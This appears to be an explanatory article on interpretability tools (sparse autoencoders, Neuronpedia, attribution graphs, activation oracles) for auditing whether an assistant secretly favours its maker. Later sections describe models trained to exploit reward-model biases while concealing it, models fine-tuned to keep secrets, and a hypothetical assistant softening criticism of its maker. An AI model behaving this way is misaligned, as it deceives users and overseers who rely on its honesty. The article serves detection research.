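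Training a decent dictionary typically takes hours on one A100 GPU. But it covers only one place in one layer, and an auditor may not know in advance which layer matters. For Gemma Scope, a collection covering the Gemma 2 models, Google DeepMind trained hundreds of dictionaries on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that this took more than a fifth of the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

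### What the training metrics miss

Developers have mostly judged dictionaries by two training metrics, reconstruction error and L0 (the average number of active features per input). Both can improve without the features becoming more meaningful. In an extreme case described by Karvonen and colleagues, a dictionary of unlimited size could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active feature and still reveal nothing about how the model represents anything.

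SAEBench scores a dictionary on eight measures. One, a reconstruction test, swaps the rebuilt activation into the model and measures how much its predictions worsen. Three others test whether a language model can describe a feature accurately, whether a single feature can detect a given concept, and whether general features unexpectedly fail to activate on examples they should cover. The remaining four involve editing features. In one, the tester edits them to make the model place Paris in Japan, then checks whether it still gives French as the city's language.

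Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs on two small models. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than the leading designs on the usual training metrics, but did best on five of the study's eight measures at ordinary levels of sparsity. With most designs, larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better and had features that were easier to describe, but separated concepts less cleanly.

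One cause is feature absorption. A feature for words beginning with S might be active on 95 per cent of them and inactive on the rest, because more specific features have taken over those words. The training loss penalises feature activation, so it favours activating one specific feature over activating a general and a specific one together. A feature for technology companies could therefore be inactive on the one company an auditor is investigating.

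Some of SAEBench's own measures have since proved unreliable. Chanin (2026) audited six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Two, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, test whether deleting a few features removes one concept without damaging others. When the test deleted 500 features, both scores fell during training, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. Spurious Correlation Removal also ranked a perfect dictionary, which Chanin built from known features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. The most reliable measure was a version of concept detection that uses 113 datasets, though even it distinguished poorly between variants of the same design.

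The case for Matryoshka SAEs rested partly on the two discredited measures, but SynthSAEBench supports it independently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features packed into 768 dimensions. Some features tended to occur together, and some implied others, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They then trained dictionaries of 4,096 features on these activations and compared the learned features with the known ones. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the known features best, even though their reconstruction was poor. The design with the best reconstruction, Matching Pursuit, did poorly at recovering features. An auditor who chooses a dictionary by its reconstruction error could therefore choose a bad one.

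Even the best dictionary detected concepts less accurately than simple probes trained on labelled examples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the F1 score, which combines how often a feature is right when active with how many true cases it detects. A perfect detector scores 1. Matryoshka features peaked at about 0.88, while the probes averaged 0.974. The artificial activations suited SAEs because each concept was built as a single direction, so real models are probably harder.

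If the newspaper editor already has labelled stories about the assistant's maker, a probe is therefore the better detector. A dictionary is more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label, but it is only one of many possible dictionaries. Chanin notes that when Paulo and Belrose retrained the same SAE from a different random start, only about 30 per cent of features recurred. Failing to find a suspicious feature in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model has no hidden problems.

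### What a visitor to Neuronpedia can do

Lin started Neuronpedia in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. Lin (2025) recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it soon became a game in which players wrote descriptions of neurons. Players submitted more than 10,000 descriptions, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin closed the game in early 2024 to focus on tools for researchers, and released the site's code and data in March 2025.

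Each feature has a page, called a dashboard, which shows the passages that activate the feature most strongly, the output tokens it makes more likely, how often it is active, and an automatic label. A visitor can also type a sentence and see whether it activates the feature. Neuronpedia shows two labels for one GPT-2 feature, "mentions of blog posts" from one language model and "references to blog posts and related content" from another.

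Visitors to Neuronpedia can find a feature in two ways. Searching by meaning compares a query with the features' labels, so "car maker" can find a feature labelled "automobile companies". Searching by inference runs the visitor's own text through the model and lists the features that the text activates most. The visitor can then steer the model with a feature at a chosen strength and see how its replies change. The site also draws attribution graphs with circuit-tracer and offers natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. All the site's functions are available through an API, so a script can repeat a search on hundreds of articles.

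In late November 2026, Neuronpedia listed 43 models, up from 11 in March 2025, and more than five terabytes of data. The models include most of Google's Gemma 2, 3 and 4 models, many of Alibaba's Qwen models, and some from Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek and the Allen Institute for AI. Gemma Scope 2, the collection for Gemma 3, has more than 64 million features by itself, according to Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*. The homepage's figure of 50 million searchable features is therefore out of date.

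Neuronpedia covers some models much less thoroughly than others. When it added Llama 3.3 70B in November 2025, the dictionary covered only one of the model's 80 layers (Neuronpedia, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*). The site lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a model but lists no dictionary release for it. It has OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b but not gpt-oss-120b, which Finke and Casper tested for corporate loyalty. Some dictionaries also lack certain functions. For example, visitors cannot search by inference on the page for Neuronpedia's *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B*.

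### When a model has no dictionary

A company that has fine-tuned its own assistant will probably not find it on Neuronpedia. A dictionary for the original model may still work, because the activations are the same size, but it may have no direction for anything the fine-tuning added. The company could train its own dictionary with SAELens and display it on a private copy of the site.

Neuronpedia also offers tools that take fewer resources than sparse autoencoders. According to its publication *The Residual Stream*, the site added pages for 8.6 million neurons in nine models in November 2026, though a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. The Jacobian Lens, from researchers at Anthropic, lists words that an activation represents. When a Qwen model works out how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens shows "spiders", a word that appears in neither the question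 nor the answer. The lens must be fitted to each model, and by July 2026 Neuronpedia offered ready-made lenses for 36 models.

ICA Lens finds directions without training a dictionary at all. It relies on independent component analysis, a statistical method from the 1990s. Along a random direction, many small influences add up, and the values for different tokens form something close to a bell curve. A meaningful direction tends to be near zero for most tokens and far from zero for a few. Liu and Han measure this with excess kurtosis. If *z* is a token's value along the direction and *m* is the average of *z*,

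excess kurtosis = average of (*z* − *m*)⁴ ÷ [average of (*z* − *m*)²]² − 3.

A bell curve scores 0, while a direction with the value 10 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest scores about 95.

To analyse a layer, ICA Lens takes a million activations, scales them to the same length and removes the correlations between their entries. It then rotates the axes until the values along each axis are as far from a bell curve as possible. It finds at most as many directions as the activation has entries, 768 for GPT-2 Small, so it can't match the detail of a large SAE dictionary. With the full number of directions, the procedure converged on 10 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, and the software retries layers that fail with fewer directions.

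To test whether the directions were meaningful, Liu and Han drew 150 at random from three small models and had expert annotators label them. The annotators were highly confident of 127 labels and could not interpret eight directions, which is a good yield for a method that needs so little compute. Liu and Han also report that ICA beat public SAEs on Targeted Probe Perturbation when the test deleted few features, but this means little because Chanin has shown how unreliable that measure is. ICA was also competitive with SAEs at detecting concepts, which is better evidence. Their project page has a tutorial for applying the method to one layer of Qwen3.6-27B, so a user with some programming experience can try it on a much larger model than the three in the study.

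### How software labels a feature, and why the label can be wrong

Experts can label 150 features by hand, but 64 million are too many, so software shows a language model the passages that activate each feature most strongly and prompts it for a short description.

To score a label, the software gives it to a language model along with some passages that activate the feature and some random ones. The model predicts which passages activate the feature, and the score is its accuracy. In Chanin's tests on a standard Gemma 2 dictionary, labels averaged 0.84. A label on Neuronpedia may have no score. For example, the site describes one feature of a small model as names of notable people, especially in the arts and entertainment, with "No Scores" underneath.

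A label can fit every passage shown to the labelling model and still miss what the feature does, because some features respond to one token in order to influence the next. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) gives the example of a Gemma 2 feature that Neuronpedia's older method had labelled "citation numbers". In every passage, the token after the one that activated the feature most was "8", so the feature's role was to predict an 8. The newer method uses the following tokens and the outputs that the feature promotes, and it produced the label "say 8". Lin concedes that it may miss patterns across longer texts, because it often works from lists of tokens without their full context.

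Labels can also be too vague to help. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the standard method produced labels like "snippets of code" for a model that OpenAI had trained only on Python code. They had to write a special version to get more specific labels, such as "for loop and its iterable".

The scoring test doesn't catch all such errors, because random passages are easy to rule out. Suppose a feature responds only to lawsuits against technology companies but is labeled "technology companies". Few random passages mention technology companies, so the label would score well even though it leaves out the lawsuits. A good score also doesn't prove that the dictionary learned anything. Chanin cites a study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features matched trained SAEs on this kind of test.

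In a harder test, Liu and Han's annotators wrote sentences that should activate a direction and similar ones that should not. One GPT-2 direction, which they labelled "Scientific research / citation", scored −16.0 on a reference in the standard format and 0.1 on a plain sentence about the same paper. The sign only shows which end of the direction is active, so −16.0 is a strong response. The direction evidently tracks the format of a citation, but someone who relied on the words "Scientific research" would expect it to respond to any discussion of research.

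Another approach is to judge a feature by its effects. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced intervention scoring, which tests whether a label explains what happens when someone changes the feature. This method explained features that the others had missed, presumably including some like "say 8".

### One search, from query to steering

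Suppose the newspaper's assistant is gpt-oss-20b and the editor wants to know whether it favours OpenAI. Searching Neuronpedia by meaning for "OpenAI" takes a few seconds and might bring up features labelled "OpenAI", "AI companies" and "ChatGPT". But the search relies on the labels, so it could miss a feature that softens criticism of OpenAI if the label is something like "cautious wording".

The editor could instead search by inference, first with a story about a data leak at OpenAI and then with the same story about Anthropic. Features that respond to both are probably about leaks or news in general, so the candidates are those that respond only to the OpenAI version. Most of these will have nothing to do with loyalty, and the editor has to decide which to pursue.

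Say the most promising candidate has the label "OpenAI". Its dashboard shows the strongest examples, and the editor can test the label with new sentences:

- "OpenAI apologised for the outage."
- "Anthropic apologised for the outage."
- "The maker of ChatGPT apologised for the outage."

If the feature activates on the first and third sentences but not the second, it probably represents the company. If it activates only on the first, that suggests it represents the name. If it activates on all three, that suggests it represents AI companies in general or even apologies. The site calculates the activations, but the editor has to think of sentences that would distinguish these explanations.

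The editor can then steer the assistant with the feature. With a large positive α, the assistant may start bringing up OpenAI in answers about cooking. This would support the label but not show loyalty, since a feature for any company might have the same effect. Removing the feature is more informative. The editor asks the assistant whether the leak was "minor" or "serious", then subtracts the feature and asks again, running both versions with many random seeds. If "minor" falls from 60 per cent of the answers to 40, the feature was making the verdict milder.

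That still might not be favouritism. Without the feature, the assistant may no longer recognise which company the story is about, and it might judge an unknown company more harshly than any familiar one. The editor should repeat the test with the Anthropic story and an Anthropic feature. If that verdict becomes harsher by the same amount, the effect is not specific to OpenAI. As with patching, the editor also needs a random direction of the same strength as a control, and more than one story.

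The editor also has to choose α. If it is too small, nothing may change, and if it is too large, the replies can turn into nonsense. If no value changes the verdict, the assistant may be impartial, but steering with SAE features is also fairly weak. Chanin cites work by Wu and colleagues in which it performed worse than prompting the model. The dictionary may also have split the concept of OpenAI across several features, in which case removing one leaves the others in place.

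## How do attribution graphs work, and how much reading do they leave to the user?

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features contributed to which others, and to the model's next token, on one prompt. A sparse autoencoder breaks down what one layer represents into features, but it doesn't show what activated them or what later layers do with them. If subtracting an "OpenAI" feature changes the assistant's verdict on a data leak, for example, the autoencoder doesn't show the steps in between. Researchers at Anthropic published the attribution graph method in March 2025, and two months later the company released circuit-tracer, a free library that draws these graphs for open-weight models.

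### Replacing each MLP with a transcoder

The MLPs are the main obstacle to tracing a feature's effect through the layers. Each neuron in an MLP adds up its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function, so the effect of strengthening one feature depends on everything else that is active at the time. A transcoder is a small network that imitates an MLP using sparse features. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but an autoencoder rebuilds the vector it receives, while a transcoder takes the MLP's input *x* and predicts the MLP's output *y*:

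*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)  and  *ŷ* = *Df* + *c*.

Training brings *ŷ* close to *y* while keeping most of the numbers in *f* at zero. A feature's row in *E* is its encoder direction, which determines what activates it. Its column in *D* is its decoder direction, which it adds to the residual stream when active.

A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the paths through the graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, while cross-layer transcoders needed only features in layer 1. The average path from input to output was 3.7 steps in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer graph.

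The shorter, cross-layer graph may be less accurate. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other through several layers. If the model works that way, the cross-layer graph does not show it. Cross-layer transcoders are also bigger, because each layer's features need a separate decoder for every layer they write to. A model with 17 MLPs requires 153 decoders instead of 17.

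### Freezing the model on one prompt

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoders gives a replacement model, which is only a rough copy of the original. The best one that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was hard because they left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for the smallest Qwen-3 model matched the original on 98.7 per cent of tokens, perhaps because that paper's prompts were more predictable.

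To study a prompt, the software runs the original model on it and uses the results to correct the copy. It adds an error term equal to whatever each transcoder missed to that transcoder's output. It also freezes the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream at their values from that run. The corrected copy then has exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.

Freezing also makes the mathematics simple. Everything between one feature's output and a later feature's input is now addition and multiplication by constants, so doubling the first feature's activation doubles its direct effect on the second. The graph draws this effect as an edge from the source feature *s* to the target feature *t*:

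*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a* × *w*,  where  *w* = *e* · *Md*.

Here *a* is the source's activation, *d* is its decoder direction and *e* is the target's encoder direction. The matrix *M* combines all routes from source to target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A cross-layer feature has one such term for each layer it writes to before the target reads, and *w* is the sum of these terms.

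If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 6 and a weight of 0.5 onto a "Texas" feature, the edge from Dallas to Texas is 6 × 0.5 = 3.0. A "state" feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4 adds 0.8, and an error term subtracts 0.5. Leaving aside a constant, the Texas feature's input is the sum of these edges, 3.3. If the Dallas feature were half as active, the predicted input would be 1.8.

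The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one. One backward pass through the model gives all the edges into a target node. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that building a whole graph with circuit-tracer took seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter version.

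### Cutting the graph down

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software prunes the graph. It first ignores the signs of the edges and divides each one by the total going into its target. In the example, the Dallas feature supplies 3.0 out of 4.3, or 70 per cent, of the Texas feature's input. The strength of a longer path is the product of its shares. If Texas supplies 40 per cent of the input to a "say Austin" feature, which in turn supplies 50 per cent of the input to the output "Austin", the path from Dallas has a strength of 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14. With the shares in a matrix *P*, the combined strength of all paths between any two nodes is

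*B* = *P* + *P*² + *P*³ + … = (*I* − *P*)⁻¹ − *I*.

The software keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. It ignores the sign of that influence, so a feature that strongly suppresses an answer ranks as high as one that strongly promotes it.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the computation a graph accounts for. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens rather than errors. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only the influence on the output that starts at the prompt rather than at an error node. On one prompt, cross-layer transcoders scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, so 39 per cent of the influence on the output came from error nodes. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. Later designs have improved on this only slowly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026),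 which divides a fixed number of active features among the layers, raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 over a per-layer equivalent.

Pruning lowers completeness further because the discarded nodes count as errors. The table shows the effect on a graph for a prompt where the model has to finish an acronym.

| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
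| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The user chooses the threshold, and a graph small enough to read can leave out almost half of what mattered.

### circuit-tracer since its release

Anthropic released circuit-tracer on 29 May 2025 with support for two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the tool's attribution graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps behind an output. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues explain in *circuit-tracer* (2025) that anyone who wanted such a graph previously had to combine several libraries that did not work well together, and that open-source work had not gone beyond models of 2 billion parameters. They tested circuit-tracer on models of up to 14 billion.

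The easiest way to use it is on Neuronpedia, where a visitor types a prompt and gets a graph a few seconds later. Lin counted almost 5,000 graphs within about two weeks of the release. Visitors can group features and, for Gemma 2 2B, steer them without writing any code. People who do write code can use a notebook, which runs on Google's free GPUs for Gemma 2 2B:

```python
import circuit_tracer as ct

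model = ct.ReplacementModel.from_pretrained("google/gemma-2-2b", "gemma")
graph = ct.attribute(model, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is")
graph.to_pt("dallas.pt")
```

The library also has a command that builds the graph, prunes it and opens it in a browser. By default, the library traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if a smaller number covers 95 per cent of the probability, and includes at most 7,500 features.

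circuit-tracer originally ran only on models that TransformerLens supported. In January 2026, version 0.3.1 added nnsight as an alternative, and Chanin and colleagues wrote that it could now handle any Transformers model if the user supplied a simple mapping of its parts. The nnsight option is slower and uses more memory, and the package page for version 0.5.0 of *circuit-tracer* still calls it experimental. Support for top-k transcoders followed in April.

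The harder requirement is transcoders for every MLP in the model. Ready-made sets exist for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, the Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion, and gpt-oss-20b, so an editor whose assistant is gpt-oss-20b could build graphs for it. One of the library's demonstrations applies base-model transcoders to a chat version of Gemma 2. As with dictionaries, though, these transcoders may miss whatever the fine-tuning added, and a new loyalty might end up in the error nodes.

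### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

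Hanna and colleagues repeated the study on Gemma 2 2B. The raw graph has one column of dots for each token and one row for each layer. Clicking a dot shows the feature's strongest examples and its largest incoming and outgoing edges. An annotated version on Neuronpedia keeps 26 nodes and sorts 19 of them into five named groups. The group "Texas" contains six features, all at the word "Dallas", in layers ranging from 4 to 20. Another group, "capital cities / say a capital city", contains four features, one of them automatically labeled "cities".

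Grouping reduces the graph to a few steps. "Dallas" activates the Texas group, the Texas and capital groups promote "Austin", and some edges also run directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". This suggests that the model uses both the two-step route and the memorised shortcut.

The attribution graph describes the replacement model, so the next step is to test it by intervening on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, while suppressing the capital features weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from the graph of a similar prompt about Oakland, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento".

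Hanna and colleagues got the same result in Gemma 2 2B. Given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model initially gave Austin a probability of 44 per cent. They multiplied the Texas activations by −4 and set the California activations to ten times their original value, only in layers 16 to 21. Sacramento's probability rose to 30 per cent and Austin's fell to 9 per cent. These changes to the activations are large, and the user has to choose both the multipliers and the layers.

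The same kind of experiment can be run in a browser. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) suppressed the "capital" group and the model answered "Texas". Suppressing the "Texas" group produced "Albany", the capital of New York. Lin calls this "pretty strong evidence" for the explanation but not proof.

### What the user does by hand

The user has to choose a prompt and an output token before the software can build a graph. This is easy in the Dallas example, because the answer is one word. The editor would need a prompt that ends just before "minor" or "serious", and could have the library trace the difference between the two words' scores. Tracing a different word in the same reply gives a different graph.

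Grouping takes more judgement. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", Ameisen and colleagues found three features that responded to "digital" in different contexts. They grouped the three because only the initial D mattered for the acronym, though the differences might matter in another prompt. They also put a feature into a group of Michael Jordan features even though it responded more strongly to the word "synergy". They tried clustering features automatically, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed.

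Features are easy to misname. Ameisen and colleagues checked their names for arithmetic features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found numerous mistakes. One feature they had taken to mean "the sum ends in 5" actually detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. No such complete test exists for a feature that seems to mean "criticism of a company", so a mistaken name could go unnoticed.

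The user must also decide which interventions could refute the explanation. In the Dallas case, if suppressing the Texas features had left "Austin" as the answer, the model might have been relying entirely on the shortcut. If adding the California features had produced "California", those features might only promote the state's name. Activating unrelated features equally strongly should not produce "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues fixed their feature groups and names before running the interventions, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results. But they typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes an intervention more likely to appear successful.

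Interpreting an attribution graph takes practice. Lindsey and colleagues write that "to a trained eye" the key mechanisms can emerge in under ten minutes and the overall picture in one to two hours, with further time for validation. They don't say how long an untrained reader would need. Hanna and colleagues call labelling and grouping "highly manual processes".

Researchers have since tried to reduce the work of reading graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes grouping features automatically, and other projects give the graph to an AI agent. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids reading the graph by using measurements of its structure to predict whether a step in a model's reasoning is wrong. This approach suits errors, which researchers can label by checking the answers, but an auditor looking for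 an unknown loyalty has no labelled examples. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended attribution graphs to a model that processes images, but human experts still derived the final circuits.

### What a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They invented the method and used a dictionary of 30 million features, so a beginner with a smaller dictionary should probably expect useful results less often. Even in the successful cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

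Error nodes are one reason attribution graphs can fail. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Unusual inputs like this are a problem for audits because a hidden behaviour may well have an unusual trigger.

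Because attention is frozen, the graph also leaves out why information moved from one token to another, and shows only what moved. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to the tokens after "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They had to investigate outside the graph to find features that mark the correct option.

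OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has tackled this by replacing the attention layers as well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Lorsa, which breaks attention into many small units that are rarely active. Since April 2026, Neuronpedia has offered graphs that combine these units with transcoders. Attention units appear as triangles, and Lin and colleagues explain that clicking on one lists the pairs of features that made it attend from one position to another. The features come in pairs because attention depends on a match between something at each position. So far, the site draws these graphs only for Qwen3-1.7B, and they give the user more nodes to read.

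Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default until a familiar name suppresses them. A graph of a confident answer about Michael Jordan does not include these features, even though their suppression helps explain the answer. An assistant might similarly soften a story about its maker by suppressing features that would have led to "serious". The editor could look for these features by comparing the graph with one for a story about a rival company, where they might be active.

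### Does the replacement work the same way as the model?

The corrected copy always matches the original's output on the prompt, but it could compute that output differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first feature from the original model. When they made the same change in the copy and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over later layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a single short step than for a chain from the prompt to the answer.

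In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a review, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. They report that several groups had written their own versions of the software and reproduced many of the original findings, including the intermediate Texas step, though mostly in small models. They also report that error nodes were often "simply too prevalent" for them to trace the important circuits.

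Their more basic objection is that transcoders can break up structure in the original model. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show features that work like entries in a lookup table, each for a particular combination of inputs. A graph may predict every answer correctly and still mislead readers about the general method. The review calls the graphs "execution traces" because they can show how a model added 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

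Improving one measure of a replacement model can worsen another. The reviewers retrained one set of transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The gap between the predictions shrank from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), whose second author is one of circuit-tracer's two lead developers, raises a further doubt. It found that many features in 13 open-source transcoders closely match a single neuron in the original MLP. In the later layers, these neuron features account for roughly half of all feature activity. The other features varied more between training runs and did not match how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. In most graphs, neuron features made up at least 40 per cent of the nodes in the last third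 of the layers, but a far smaller share in the early layers.

This weakens the original case for transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues had found that individual neurons made a much worse replacement model. Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed this, but when they added a simple trained correction to the strongest neurons' output, the result predicted the original model's next tokens better than transcoders did. Transcoders still have an advantage with narrow concepts. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6 per cent of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Company names are often two-word phrases, so an auditor might need transcoders to find them. But if an explanation depends on early features that match no neuron, it would be sensible to check whether another transcoder gives the same explanation.

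### A loyalty that shows only sometimes

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model with a hidden goal. Other researchers had trained it to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score replies during training, and not to reveal this when asked. Lindsey and colleagues found one feature that represented these biases. It was active in all 100 short chats they tried, but in only one of the 100 when they removed the chat format. The model often added a verse about the poem to poems it wrote, and the graph connected this habit to the bias features. Suppressing those features reduced the share of replies with the extra verse from about 48 per cent to 12 per cent.

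If an assistant's loyalty were tied to its role in this way, a graph of almost any chat might include it. But this case was favourable because Lindsey and colleagues knew what the goal was and had trained a transcoder on that model, using text that described the biases. Even so, when the model showed one of its habits, recommending chocolate as a soup ingredient, the strongest paths mostly bypassed the bias features and ran straight from general cooking features to "chocolate". A company's training might similarly teach an assistant to use mild words about lawsuits without involving any feature that represents the company.

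A loyalty that depends on context is harder to find. Suppose the assistant is impartial about product launches and lenient toward OpenAI only when someone accuses the company of wrongdoing. The graph for a prompt about a launch would omit the features involved, because they would be inactive. The editor needs a prompt that triggers the behaviour, and ideally a matching one about Anthropic. Comparing the two graphs could suggest where the verdicts diverge, and an intervention could test it. A full article may be too long, since longer texts activate more features. When Neuronpedia added Qwen3-4B in August 2025, it limited prompts to 64 tokens.

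The weights between features don't depend on the prompt, so in principle an auditor could look there for a loyalty without triggering it. Ameisen and colleagues tried reading these weights directly and found interference: because millions of features share the residual stream, many pairs have large weights even though they are never active together. Filtering by how often features occur together removes many of these false connections but risks removing real ones in which one feature keeps another inactive. Hanna and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to combine graphs from many prompts into one coherent mechanism.

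A graph with no sign of loyalty is therefore weak evidence that the model has none. Suppose the editor initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the model has a loyalty. Suppose also that a graph would reveal an active loyalty a quarter of the time, the success rate that Lindsey and colleagues report for their own prompts. If the prompt is certain to trigger the loyalty, finding nothing lowers the chance to 43 per cent. If only one prompt in ten triggers it and the editor has picked one at random, the chance falls to just over 49 per cent.

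## Can tools that answer in plain language replace expert reading?

Someone has to read pages of example passages to interpret an SAE feature, and work through dozens of nodes to interpret an attribution graph. Three newer methods put activations directly into words. Activation oracles answer questions about an activation, natural language autoencoders describe it in a few short paragraphs, and the Jacobian lens lists words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce. With such tools, the newspaper editor could apparently ask whether the assistant is protecting its maker.

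### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that developers have fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one from a copy of the model they want to examine. The user runs the target model on some text, saves a few activations and writes a prompt for the oracle:

```
Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?
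```

The first three question marks are placeholders. At each one, the software adds a saved activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h*, early in the network:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖.

The double bars stand for a vector's length. The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so activations from different layers enter at a similar strength. The oracle then outputs its answer as ordinary text.

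Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. None of the activations in these examples came from a model with a secret. Some examples were questions about the instructions the target model was following, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In the largest group, about 600,000 examples, the task was to give the words just before or after the saved activations.

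The tests used models with secrets, including 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to play Taboo, a game in which the model hints at a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box method, which used the logit lens. On a version of Llama 3.3 70B that follows coded instructions and keeps them secret, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. In another experiment, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies and gave them only a person's name. Oracles for the open-weight models recovered about 14 per cent of the facts, such as a favourite food, while the same models without oracle training recovered about 5 per cent.

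Getting these results took a single question, whereas the earlier methods needed a pipeline tuned to each task. But an oracle with 21 per cent accuracy is wrong almost four times in five, and its wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones because it isn't trained to express uncertainty.

### Natural language autoencoders

The wording of a question can also influence the answer. An oracle asked whether the assistant is protecting OpenAI could produce a plausible "yes" from the question alone. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which researchers at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, don't require a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two copies of the target model. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one word in a fixed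 prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those passages and tries to reproduce the activation. An NLA has the same design as a sparse autoencoder, except that it represents the activation in English instead of with features from a dictionary.

The verbaliser initially writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as a word. To get it started, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model would need to track at the end of each one. Both copies train on these summaries. The verbaliser then writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning favours those from which the reconstructor gets closest to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

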